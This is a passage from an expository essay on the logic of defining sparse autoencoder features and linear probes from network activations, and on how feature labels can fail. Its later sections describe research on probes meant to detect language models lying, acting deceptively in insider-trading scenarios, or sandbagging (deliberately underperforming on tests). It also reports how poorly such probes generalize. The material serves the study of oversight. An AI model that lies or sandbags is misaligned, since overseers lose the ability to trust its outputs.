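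The TopK encoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Whether one feature is on therefore depends on all the others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call such features relative, and call ReLU features absolute. It might look as if the definition of a relative feature has to mention other new symbols, but the competing values are also weighted sums of activations. For each other feature j, let cⱼ be 1 if zⱼ exceeds zᵢ, or if the two are equal and j is the lower number, and let cⱼ be 0 otherwise. Then:

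fᵢ(x) = y if and only if either the cⱼ add up to less than k and y = ReLU(zᵢ(x)), or they add up to k or more and y = 0

The rule for equal values comes from Zhang and colleagues, who break ties by a fixed ordering of the features. Without such a rule, two features could tie for the last place and the definition would not determine which one is on.

Suppose the two-neuron layer has a second feature, g, with weighted sum a₁ − 0.5, and that k is 1, so f can be on only if its sum is at least as large as g's. On an input with activations 0.9 and 0.3, the sum for f is 0.2 and the sum for g is 0.4, so f is off, although a ReLU encoder would have given it the value 0.2. The condition that f's sum is at least g's is a₁ + a₂ − 1 ≥ a₁ − 0.5, which simplifies to a₂ ≥ 0.5. So f is on exactly when a₁ + a₂ > 1 and a₂ ≥ 0.5, a definition that doesn't mention g. Definitions in real SAEs are much longer.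 Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and the full definition of each feature contains the weights of all 16 million, so retraining one feature also changes the definitions of the others.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between the encoders geometrically. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is on throughout one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A TopK feature is on in a union of pyramid-shaped regions. Their boundaries are also flat, because they lie where two weighted sums are equal or one of them is zero. Inequalities between weighted sums are therefore enough to describe both shapes.

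One encoder produces features that aren't functions of an input's activations alone, at least during training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so the same text can turn a feature on in one batch and leave it off in another. Defining such a feature requires a base vocabulary that can refer to batches, because the feature is a function of both an input and a batch. After training, the method replaces selection across the batch with a fixed threshold, which it estimates by averaging the smallest positive value in each batch over a number of batches. The features then have the JumpReLU definition.

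Other features draw on more than one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses crosscoders, which extract features across layers. If a feature is a weighted sum of activations from layers 5 and 6, its definition needs symbols for both, so a base vocabulary that covers only layer 5 may be too small. But if the base theory includes the network's weights, each layer 6 activation can be explicitly defined in terms of layer 5 activations, and the layer 6 symbols can be eliminated too. In a language model, this definition must also include the activations at earlier tokens, because the network moves information from one token to another between layers.

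A linear probe is the simplest case. It defines a predicate P:

P(x) if and only if **w** · **a**(x) + b > 0

Probes can also take SAE features as their input. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. For each dataset, they trained a separate probe on each feature and recorded the best result. Such a probe is defined in terms of zᵢ, which is defined using only activations, so a statement about the probe can be translated into the base vocabulary in two steps.

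### The arithmetic that the definitions need

All of these definitions use only addition, multiplication and the order of the real numbers. Most can do without multiplication, because computers store weights as fractions, and multiplication by a fixed fraction can be expressed as repeated addition. For example, y = 0.75x if and only if y + y + y + y = x + x + x. A ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK feature with stored weights therefore needs only addition, order and the number 1.

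Multiplication becomes necessary when both factors vary from input to input. Gao and colleagues prepare each list of activations by subtracting its mean and then dividing by the resulting list's length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The length r is the only non-negative number whose square equals that sum, and y is the result of dividing u by r if and only if r · y = u. This equation determines y unless all the activations are equal, which makes r 0. The researcher must either show that this never happens or stipulate a result for that case.

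On the two-neuron layer, this preparation keeps only which of the two activations is larger, so it turns inputs A and B into the same pair, roughly 0.71 and −0.71. N is true of A and false of B, so it cannot be defined in terms of the prepared numbers. A real layer loses far less information, but it still matters whether the base vocabulary refers to the original activations or the prepared ones.

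Formulas that use only addition, multiplication and order can't define the exponential function. Any function they define is eventually smaller than some fixed power of its input, and the exponential function outgrows every power. Many probes report a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the probe's weighted sum. This probability isn't definable either, because dividing it by one minus itself gives eᶻ. The yes-or-no verdict is still definable, since the probability exceeds one half exactly when z exceeds 0.

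If a researcher adds the exponential function to the base vocabulary, the probability has an explicit definition, and adding it is conservative in the usual way. This doesn't require an algorithm for deciding which statements are theorems, and there may no longer be one. Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Macintyre and Wilkie later found one that also covers exponentials, but their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about which numbers satisfy polynomial equations.

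Computers store activations in a finite number of bits, not as exact real numbers. If each activation takes up 16 bits, it has at most 65,536 possible values, and the two-neuron layer has at most about 4.3 billion possible pairs. In principle, a table can then define any function of these pairs, including exponentials, provided that the base language has a name for each value.

However, rounding changes which theorems are true. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. In exact arithmetic, if a₂ is 1 and a₁ is above 0, the sum exceeds 1 and N holds. But if a₁ is 0.0001, the computer rounds the sum to 1.00 and N fails. The order of addition can also change the result. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. A feature with a threshold of 1005 would be off in the first calculation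 and on in the second. If the hardware doesn't always add in the same order, the computed feature isn't strictly a function of the activations. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the base theory describes exact arithmetic or the arithmetic of a particular machine.

### Weights learned from labelled data

The weights of a coffee probe depend on which texts people labeled as being about coffee. Those labels aren't among the activations, so the probe's formula may seem to bring outside information into the theory.

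But after training, the weights are only numbers. Suppose that training produces this definition:

P(x) if and only if a₁(x) + a₂(x) − 1.35 > 0

Someone who picked the number 1.35 by rolling dice would have the same definition and could prove the same theorems from it. The formula does not imply that the number came from coffee texts, or that P is true of 95 out of 100 new texts about coffee. Those are two further claims, and both use the word "coffee", which the base vocabulary lacks.

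A defender of the objection could include the training in the definition by defining the weights as the numbers that best fit the labelled texts. This is a different definition, and it requires a base vocabulary with symbols for the labels. It also requires that exactly one set of numbers fits best, which is often false. Suppose A is labelled as coffee and B and C are not. The probe above separates them perfectly and gives A a probability of 0.59 of being about coffee. If we multiply both weights and the offset by 10, the boundary stays the same, but the probability for A rises to 0.97 and the probabilities for B and C fall, so the fit improves. Multiplying by 100 instead improves it further. Unless the training procedure penalises large weights, there are no best weights, and the weights a researcher gets depend on when training stopped.

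Labels make a practical difference. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text. Without labelled examples, the neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text. Labels help a researcher choose one formula from the enormous number that the base language could already express. Outside information also guides the choice of a neuron. Shone and Dunlap chose theirs using text descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, but a neuron's activation is still only a number that the network computes.

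### The data processing inequality

Probability theory has a counterpart to conservativeness, which concerns how much one quantity reveals about another. The *mutual information* between a target Y and the activations **a** is:

I(Y; **a**) = Σ p(y, **a**) log₂ [ p(y, **a**) / ( p(y) p(**a**) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values. The result is the average number of bits that the activations reveal about Y, and it is zero if the two are independent. Y can be anything that varies with the text, including its topic or its next word. If F is a feature computed from **a**, the *data processing inequality* states that:

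I(Y; F) ≤ I(Y; **a**)

The proof splits up the information that **a** and F jointly give about Y in two ways:

I(Y; **a**, F) = I(Y; **a**) + I(Y; F | **a**) = I(Y; F) + I(Y; **a** | F)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(Y; F | **a**) is the information F gives about Y to someone who already has **a**. This is zero, because anyone who has the activations can compute F. I(Y; **a**, F) therefore equals I(Y; **a**), so adding the feature to the activations adds no information about any target. This equation is the closest analogue of conservativeness. The inequality follows from it because I(Y; **a** | F) can't be negative.

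Suppose inputs A, B and C are equally likely, and Y is the identity of the input. Each input produces different activations, so the activations provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about Y. N shows only whether the input is A, so it provides about 0.92 bits. If Y is instead just whether the input is A, the activations and N both provide about 0.92 bits.

The result is more general than the logical one because Y doesn't have to be expressible in terms of activations, and the feature can include random noise as long as that noise is independent of Y given **a**.

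That condition can fail on the texts used to train a probe. Suppose coin flips determine the labels, so the activations carry no information about them. If the layer has more neurons than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually still reproduce every label, because training in effect stores the labels in its weights. On new texts it will be right only half the time. So the objection about labelled data is correct in this one respect, and researchers deal with it by testing probes on texts not used in training.

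The inequality does not limit *usable* information, which is the part that a predictor of some restricted kind can extract. Computing the right feature first can increase how much such a predictor can extract.

### When the base theory is complete

A theory is *complete* if, for every statement S in its vocabulary, it proves either S or not S. (Gödel's completeness theorem uses the word in a different sense.) The obvious way to get a complete theory of a network is to include every true statement about its activations. Andréka and Németi write Th(M) for the set of all statements true in a model M. This set is always complete because every statement is either true or false in M.

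Sometimes a much weaker base theory is enough. Some networks use only weighted sums and ReLU, with fractions as weights and lists of real numbers as inputs. The weights of such a network define every activation explicitly in terms of the input, so we can translate any statement about activations into one about real numbers alone. Tarski showed that the usual axioms for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order are complete. Those axioms and the network's weights therefore settle every such statement about the network's activations.

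A language model that reads a limited number of tokens has finitely many possible inputs. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, of which there are about 10³⁰¹ for GPT-2. Running the model on all of them would settle every question about its activations on texts of that length, but nobody could do it.

Now let T be a complete theory, and let D be any statement with new symbols such that T + D is consistent. Then T + D is conservative over T:

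1. Suppose T + D proves a base statement S that T doesn't prove.
2. Since T is complete, it proves not S, and so does T + D.
3. Then T + D proves both S and not S, so it is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

The proof doesn't depend on D being a definition. D could be the statement that N holds of exactly two inputs, without specifying which, or that every input on which a₁ exceeds 0.5 mentions coffee. Reading the texts might show that the second statement is false, but adding it is still conservative if "mentions coffee" is a new symbol, because nothing in the base theory could contradict it. So if the base theory fully describes the network, the argument's conclusion is true but trivial, because it applies equally to a feature's formula and to an arbitrary claim about coffee.

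Eliminability still distinguishes an explicit definition of N from a statement that only constrains N. If D is an explicit definition, T + D is complete, as T is, because every statement that uses N translates into one that T proves or refutes. If D is only the statement that N holds of exactly two inputs out of three or more, T + D proves neither that N holds of A nor that it does not.

Completeness also makes it easier to show that a set of axioms defines a new symbol. An exercise by Andréka and Németi concerns axioms that allow at most one interpretation of the symbol in each model of a complete theory. If the axioms have an interpretation in one model, they have one in every model. By Beth's theorem, some formula φ in the old vocabulary defines the symbol. The statement that φ satisfies the axioms is also in the old vocabulary, so a complete theory proves it if it is true in one model.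 For a network with a complete theory, it is therefore enough to check that such axioms have an interpretation in the network itself.

### Finite records and weaker languages

In practice, researchers know a few general facts, such as bounds, and the activations on some texts. Over a partial theory like this, a definition is still conservative, but many of the claims that come with it are not. Let E be a text whose activations nobody has recorded, and let D be the explicit definition of N.

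| Addition | Bounds only | Bounds and the record of A, B and C | Complete theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | conservative | conservative | conservative |
| D, and N holds of some input | creative | conservative | conservative |
| D, and N holds of E | creative | creative | conservative or inconsistent |

The last row is the kind of prediction that a useful label provides, since the record doesn't show that a₁(E) + a₂(E) exceeds 1. Over the complete theory, the same claim is either already provable or contradicts the theory. The argument about formulas is substantive only over partial theories, because only a partial theory can be consistently extended with a claim it doesn't already prove.

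Researchers often describe features in terms that apply only to a finite record. Gao and colleagues call a feature *dead* if it has not been above zero on any of 10 million tokens, and about 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. "The feature is never on" translates into the statement that its weighted sum never exceeds the level needed to turn it on, for any input. A finite record implies this only if it covers every possible input. Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons to write new texts, some of which activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A theory based only on that corpus could neither have implied nor ruled out that such texts exist.

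A base theory can also be weak because its language is limited. Suppose the language has addition, multiplication by fixed numbers and equality, but no symbol for "greater than". It can express every weighted sum, so it can define the quantity zᵢ that an encoder computes first. But it can't define ReLU, because it could then express the condition x ≥ 0 as ReLU(x) = x. Any condition on a single number x in this language is equivalent to a combination of equations such as 3x − 6 = 0, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each equation is true of one number, of none or of all, so the condition holds for finitely many numbers or for all but finitely many. The language can't express x ≥ 0, which holds for infinitely many numbers and fails for infinitely many.

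For someone restricted to linear functions, then, even the simplest SAE feature is a new concept, and it can come with new consequences. The linear language can't state that activations lie between 0 and 1. If a researcher adds "greater than" and its usual axioms to define the feature, and also adds these bounds, it follows that a₁(x) is never 2. The linear language can state this, but a linear theory might not have proved it.

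### Neurons or directions as the base vocabulary

The base vocabulary has so far had one symbol for each neuron. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", a view that the late-2026 work on neurons disputes.

Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image network that supplied much of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated things. Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had a separate neuron for each kind. Superposition predicts that the smaller networks would instead pack unrelated things together. Cammarata attributes most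 of the remaining mixtures to neurons that start with a single idea and expand from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Shone and Dunlap make a related case by looking at what a neuron adds to the network's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 becomes active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active leaves out this effect, without which the combination looks arbitrary.

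These findings affect which symbols people can read, but replacing neurons with another complete set of directions doesn't change what follows from the theory. The switch from a₁ and a₂ to their sum and difference was one example, and the same reasoning applies to any layer. Let M be an invertible matrix, and define new coordinates **b** = M**a**. Translating a statement about neurons into these coordinates and back replaces **a** with M⁻¹M**a**, which equals **a**, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent. A feature with weights **w** has weights **w**M⁻¹ in the new coordinates, keeps the same offset, and is on for the same inputs.

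Whether a neuron mixes several meanings thus depends on how it relates to human words. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that turn a neuron on as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. A neuron that is on for tigers and cars has two meanings for people who have a word for each but no single word for both. Its formula is still as definite as that of a neuron that responds only to tigers.

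SAE features usually aren't an invertible change of coordinates. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that as long as the same features stay on, their values are weighted sums of the activations plus offsets. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers at each token. If 32 features are on, their values give 32 equations, which cannot determine 768 unknowns. Many different lists of activations give the same feature values, so a theory that mentions only features isn't equivalent to one about activations.

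In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whether a definition needs exponentials can depend on whether the base vocabulary is the neurons or the residual stream. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the rescaled residual stream, g and u, and its activation is u · g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If the residual stream is the base vocabulary, neurons are defined symbols, and their definitions need exponentials. If the neurons are basic, an SAE feature or a linear probe that reads from them can be defined without exponentials.

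The choice of coordinates does matter when a researcher keeps only some of them, since N can be defined from a₁ + a₂ but not from a₁ alone. Tigges and colleagues tested how well a real network predicts when only some of its neurons are kept. Their model sends each token through a few of its groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in that token's experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

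That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rises about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons, so a partial vocabulary of neurons that predicts well enough gets longer as models grow.

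## When the name is a word that already has a meaning

The formula for quantity 9463 in Llama 3.1 adds no information beyond the activations, whatever new symbol we give it. But "coffee" is a word people already apply to texts they read. A researcher who gives a feature this name claims that the feature sorts texts the way readers do, and that claim can be wrong.

### Stipulating, describing and explicating

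Calling the feature N is a stipulation, since N had no earlier use, but calling it "coffee" is usually closer to a descriptive definition, which has to fit the way people already use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three standards of fit for such definitions. A definition is *extensionally* adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and *intensionally* adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else could have been first. "Water is H₂O" meets both standards, on the common view that nothing else could have been water. The third and strictest standard requires both sides of the definition to have the same sense. "Water is H₂O" fails it because "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, even though they refer to the same substance.

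No weighted sum of activations has the same sense as "coffee", since people understand the word without knowing anything about Llama. At best, a researcher can show that the formula and the word apply to the same texts, and can check this only for texts someone has both read and run through the network. That no possible text would be a counterexample remains a conjecture.

An *explicative* definition, or explication, lies between stipulation and description. It keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and changes the others. For example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This preserves the essential fact that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members do too. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair. Nobody had that in mind before, but mathematicians don't object to it.

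Researchers who study deception need an explication of "lying", because the everyday word is vague when applied to machines. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a language model as lying if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false, without the intention to deceive that everyday usage normally requires. They also require the model to hold the belief in the context where it makes the statement, so that a lie detector has something to detect. This definition is better judged by whether it picks out the cases that matter for safety than by whether it exactly matches the everyday meaning.

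Researchers can also use an old word more modestly. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that a description can fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. The police might introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, then use it for that man even when discussing how he might never have killed anyone. Similarly, a researcher could use "the coffee feature" to name the feature with the highest average value on a particular set of coffee texts. This requires only that one feature has the highest average, and it implies nothing about new texts. But a reader who finds "coffee" in a list of labels can't tell that the researcher used the word only to pick out that feature.

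### Carnap's reduction sentences

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, examined words whose use depends on tests, such as "soluble in water". If we define a thing as soluble when it dissolves whenever anyone puts it in water, then anything never put in water counts as soluble, because it never failed to dissolve. This includes a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever having been in water, although wood isn't soluble. Similarly, if we define a text as being about coffee when everyone who reads it judges that it is, then every text that nobody has read is about coffee.

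Carnap's solution was to say what the word means only where someone has carried out the test: if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The general form, with Q₃ as the new predicate, is:

if Q₁(x), then: Q₃(x) if and only if Q₂(x)

Q₁ is the test condition and Q₂ is the result. Carnap calls this a *bilateral reduction sentence* and holds that it has no factual content. It is conservative because we can make it true in any model of the old theory, whatever the facts about Q₁ and Q₂ are, by letting Q₃ hold of exactly the things that have both.

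However, Q₃ is not eliminable, because the sentence does not determine whether it applies to things that have not undergone the test. We could make Q₃ false of all of them by defining it as "Q₁ and Q₂", or true of all of them by defining it as "not Q₁, or Q₂". Carnap thought that scientists want neither definition and prefer to leave these cases open until they discover further laws. For example, given the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, we can conclude that the match is insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve.

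A *reduction pair* has separate conditions for applying the word and for withholding it:

if Q₁(x), then: if Q₂(x), then Q₃(x)

if Q₄(x), then: if Q₅(x), then not Q₃(x)

Suppose that something has all four of the old properties. The first sentence implies that it has Q₃, and the second implies that it does not. The pair therefore implies a statement S in which Q₃ does not appear:

nothing has Q₁, Q₂, Q₄ and Q₅ together

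In general, S is a factual claim that could be false. But for a bilateral reduction sentence, Q₄ is the same as Q₁ and Q₅ is "not Q₂". S then rules out only things that both have and lack Q₂, so S is a truth of logic.

Several bilateral reduction sentences can also have factual content together when none has any alone. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the deflection of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver it separates from a solution. If we adopt one sentence for each method, together they imply a law of physics that doesn't mention current, namely that a certain deflection of the needle always goes with a certain amount of silver per minute.

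Any reduction pair is equivalent to a claim, S, together with a convention, "if S is true, then both reduction sentences are true". The convention alone is conservative, because every model lets us interpret Q₃ in a way that makes the convention true. If S is true in the model, we can let Q₃ hold of whatever has both Q₁ and Q₂. If S is false, any interpretation of Q₃ will do. The pair can therefore be wrong only if S is false, and a researcher can test S without first deciding what the new word means.

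### Two probes for one word

Suppose a researcher trains deception probes at layers 5 and 20 of a network. Write p₅(x) and p₂₀(x) for their weighted sums, including the offsets, and suppose the researcher lets both define the same predicate:

Deceptive(x) if and only if p₅(x) > 0

Deceptive(x) if and only if p₂₀(x) > 0

Either line alone is an explicit definition and proves nothing new about activations. Together they imply:

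for every input x, p₅(x) > 0 if and only if p₂₀(x) > 0

Together, the two definitions imply that the probes never disagree. This statement contains only base symbols, and bounds on the activations don't imply it, so the second definition is creative once the researcher has adopted the first. If the base theory includes a text on which p₅ is 0.3 and p₂₀ is −0.1, the definitions make that text both deceptive and not deceptive, and the theory becomes inconsistent.

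Researchers routinely train probes for one category at several layers. For example, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and chose layer 33. Two probes with different accuracy on the same texts must disagree on at least one text, so they can't both define the same word. A researcher can give the two probes different names, and both definitions are then conservative. Alternatively, the researcher can use one probe, say the one at layer 20, to define "deception". "The probe at layer 5 also detects deception" is then an ordinary claim to test.

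### A threshold and a human judge

Most labels link a feature to human judgment instead of to another probe. Take the feature f on the two-neuron layer, where f = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), and suppose that people sometimes read a text and judge it unrelated to coffee. A researcher adopts two rules:

if f(x) > 0.5, then Coffee(x)

if people judge x unrelated, then not Coffee(x)

This is a reduction pair, and it implies that no text passes the threshold and is also judged unrelated.

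If the base vocabulary covers both activations and judgments, the pair is creative. The bounds on a₁ and a₂ allow people to judge input A, where f is 0.7, to be unrelated to coffee, but the pair rules this out.

The same pair is conservative over activations alone. Any model of the base theory can be extended to make both rules true, by having Coffee hold of exactly the inputs where f exceeds 0.5 and having nobody judge anything unrelated. This changes no fact about a₁ or a₂, so adding the pair proves nothing about activations that the base theory didn't already prove.

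However, this changes once the theory includes an actual judgment. Suppose people read a text E that nobody has run through the network and judge it unrelated. The pair then implies that f(E) is at most 0.5, so a₁(E) + a₂(E) is at most 1.5. This is a prediction about activations alone, and the bounds don't imply it. A label yields predictions about the network only when combined with facts about how people judge the text. A theory that includes only activations has no such facts, so the label can look like a mere abbreviation.

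The claim is false for the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1, which turns on for sentences about coffins that readers would judge unrelated to coffee. Ronge and colleagues found similar failures in a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which also turns on for text about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure, and in one labeled "Morocco", which responds to the letters "mor" in other words. A researcher can change the label, for example to "words containing 'coff'", and different predictions then follow from the new label. Raising the threshold would help only if the feature's activation were always higher on texts about coffee than on texts about coffins.

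The two rules allow the feature to miss any number of coffee texts. Both would be true even if f never exceeded 0.5. To exclude that case, a researcher needs a third rule stating that f exceeds 0.5 on any text people judge to be about coffee.

### Properties of the text and properties of the world

A label might fail because the researcher picked the wrong formula, or because no formula would have worked. Padoa's method distinguishes these two kinds of failure. If two cases have the same activations but differ in the labelled property, nothing computed from activations can define that property.

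For properties of the text itself, there are almost certainly no such cases. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different activations at their last token. Their proof first takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth, this function is *real-analytic*, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the distance isn't zero for all weights. They then show that if the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, ordinary training by gradient descent also has probability zero of ending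 in that set. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result extends from two prompts to all of them.

The proof covers idealised networks with exact real numbers, and someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting values. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the closest pair was 0.62 apart at the last layer, and the collision threshold was 0.000001. They also took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's activations without error, although it used the activations at every token, not just the last.

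The result can fail when activations are rounded coarsely. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits, which still lets the activations take many more values than rounding them to 4 bits would.

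Whether a text mentions coffee depends only on the text, so activations differ between a prompt that mentions coffee and one that doesn't. Since there are finitely many prompts of limited length, some formula over the activations defines "mentions coffee" exactly, even if it is only an enormous table. So when a coffee feature fails, the information was in the activations but the feature's formula didn't extract it.

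Truth, however, can't always be defined by a probe. The sentence "it is raining in Lisbon" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, but a network gives it the same activations on both days, apart from rounding differences between runs. Padoa's method requires two cases like these, and they show that no probe can define the truth of such sentences. A probe also can't define the intentions of the person typing, since an honest borrower and a fraudster can type the same promise to repay a loan. A sentence like "water boils at 100°C at sea level" has the same truth value every day, so a table could match the truth of all such sentences. But the table would be only extensionally adequate, because the activations alone do not imply anything about water.

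Under the definition of lying that Cooney and colleagues use, a statement must be false to be a lie. Suppose a language model says a shop is closed while believing it is open. The model has lied if the shop is open but not if the owner has closed early, although its activations are the same in both cases. A probe could therefore at most detect that the model is stating something it believes to be false. That may be all a safety researcher wants, but it is a different property from lying.

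A single feature discards most of the information in a layer, so it is much easier to find two texts that agree on the feature but differ in the labelled property. Quantity 9463 is off on "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema", and also on words that have nothing to do with coffee, so whether it is on or off can't define "related to coffee".

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a single feature can match a word. They treat the word as a set of inputs and measure the mismatch by counting the members that leave the feature off and the non-members that turn it on. A ReLU feature can match the word perfectly only if a flat boundary separates members from non-members. Suppose a coffee text has activations (0.5, 0.5), and two other texts have (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). Any weighted sum's value for the coffee text is the average of its values for the other two, so it can't be above zero for the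 coffee text alone. Two features together can distinguish the coffee text from the other two. If one is on when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 0.7 and the other when it is below 1.3, only the coffee text turns on both.

Even this doesn't work if the outer two texts are the ones about coffee. Every ReLU feature that is on for both of them is also on for the text between them, so requiring several features to be on together can't pick out the outer two without including the middle one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a perfect match on recorded inputs doesn't establish what the feature does in regions where nobody has data.

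### How well labels fit features

Researchers score an automatic label by how well it predicts the feature's values on other texts, which tests part of the link between the label and the feature. But the language model that writes the label receives only texts where the feature is on, so it has no direct evidence of relevant texts where the feature is off.

Labellers can also disagree about the same feature. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, examined the features that activate on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. For one, the human label was "physical/human-body-related verbs", while the automatic label referred to physical actions involving force or effort. The texts with the highest values contained phrases such as "eyes fluttered shut", which fit the human label better. The feature's formula is the same under both labels,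 but the labels lead to different predictions.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features miss relevant texts. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as its chance of turning on for texts similar to its known examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that turn it on, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new ones of the same kind, and scored the feature by the share of new passages that turned it on. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so a bad label couldn't lower the score. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions had made the new passages less likely to turn the feature on, apparently because some labels were too general.

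Most features did well on this test, including many in an SAE with a million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But among 1,347 of that SAE's features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 turned on for half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 for a fifth or fewer. One possible explanation is that the new passages weren't really similar to the features' known examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to turn the feature on to be indistinguishable from the examples, almost as high as the 83% for passages that had turned it on.

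A feature can therefore have a high label score and still miss most of what its label covers. The extent of the problem is uncertain because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that needed more context than a short passage provides, which together made up about 79% of the features in the million-feature SAE. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

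One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. Grindrod gives the example of an SAE that could have one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both would then be on whenever "Lily" appears. Training penalises this, so the SAE can do better if the "Lily" feature alone turns on for those texts and also represents that the name is a woman's. The general feature then turns on for women's names other than "Lily".

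A labeller who sees only texts that turn on the general feature will find many women's names and probably label it "women's names". Every one of those texts fits the label, so the labeller won't see the exception, but anyone who uses the label to predict the feature's value on "Lily" will be wrong. Matryoshka SAEs, which train groups of features at different levels of generality, reduce absorption. However, Tian and colleagues found that their features also become less sensitive as the SAE grows.

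### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

A probe's label comes from its training data, so the usual way to test the label is to try the probe on a different kind of data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's true and false answers to questions about 12 facts in one of three fields (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The probe separated honest answers from lies perfectly in every combination, but the prompts that produced the lies followed the same template in all three fields. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, in which case the results would support the label "answers to this kind of prompt" just as well as "deception".

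The results are worse when the situation changes along with the subject. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was sometimes deceptive. They tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They measured the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one (guessing gives 0.5). The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and only 0.606 on sandbagging.

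Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on the new datasets scored 0.869 on sandbagging and above 0.93 on the other two. These probes used only the 100 directions along which activations varied most in the role-playing data. The activations therefore contained the information, but the weights that worked for role-playing used the wrong part of it. When they used the new data to select 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe with weights from the role-playing data alone scored almost as well as the probes trained on the new datasets.

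Verbal descriptions helped find such directions without using the new data. A language model described each of the 100 directions based on texts with extreme values on it, then rated how well the contrast would carry over to other situations. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions therefore added predictive information here, but much more on one dataset than on the other.

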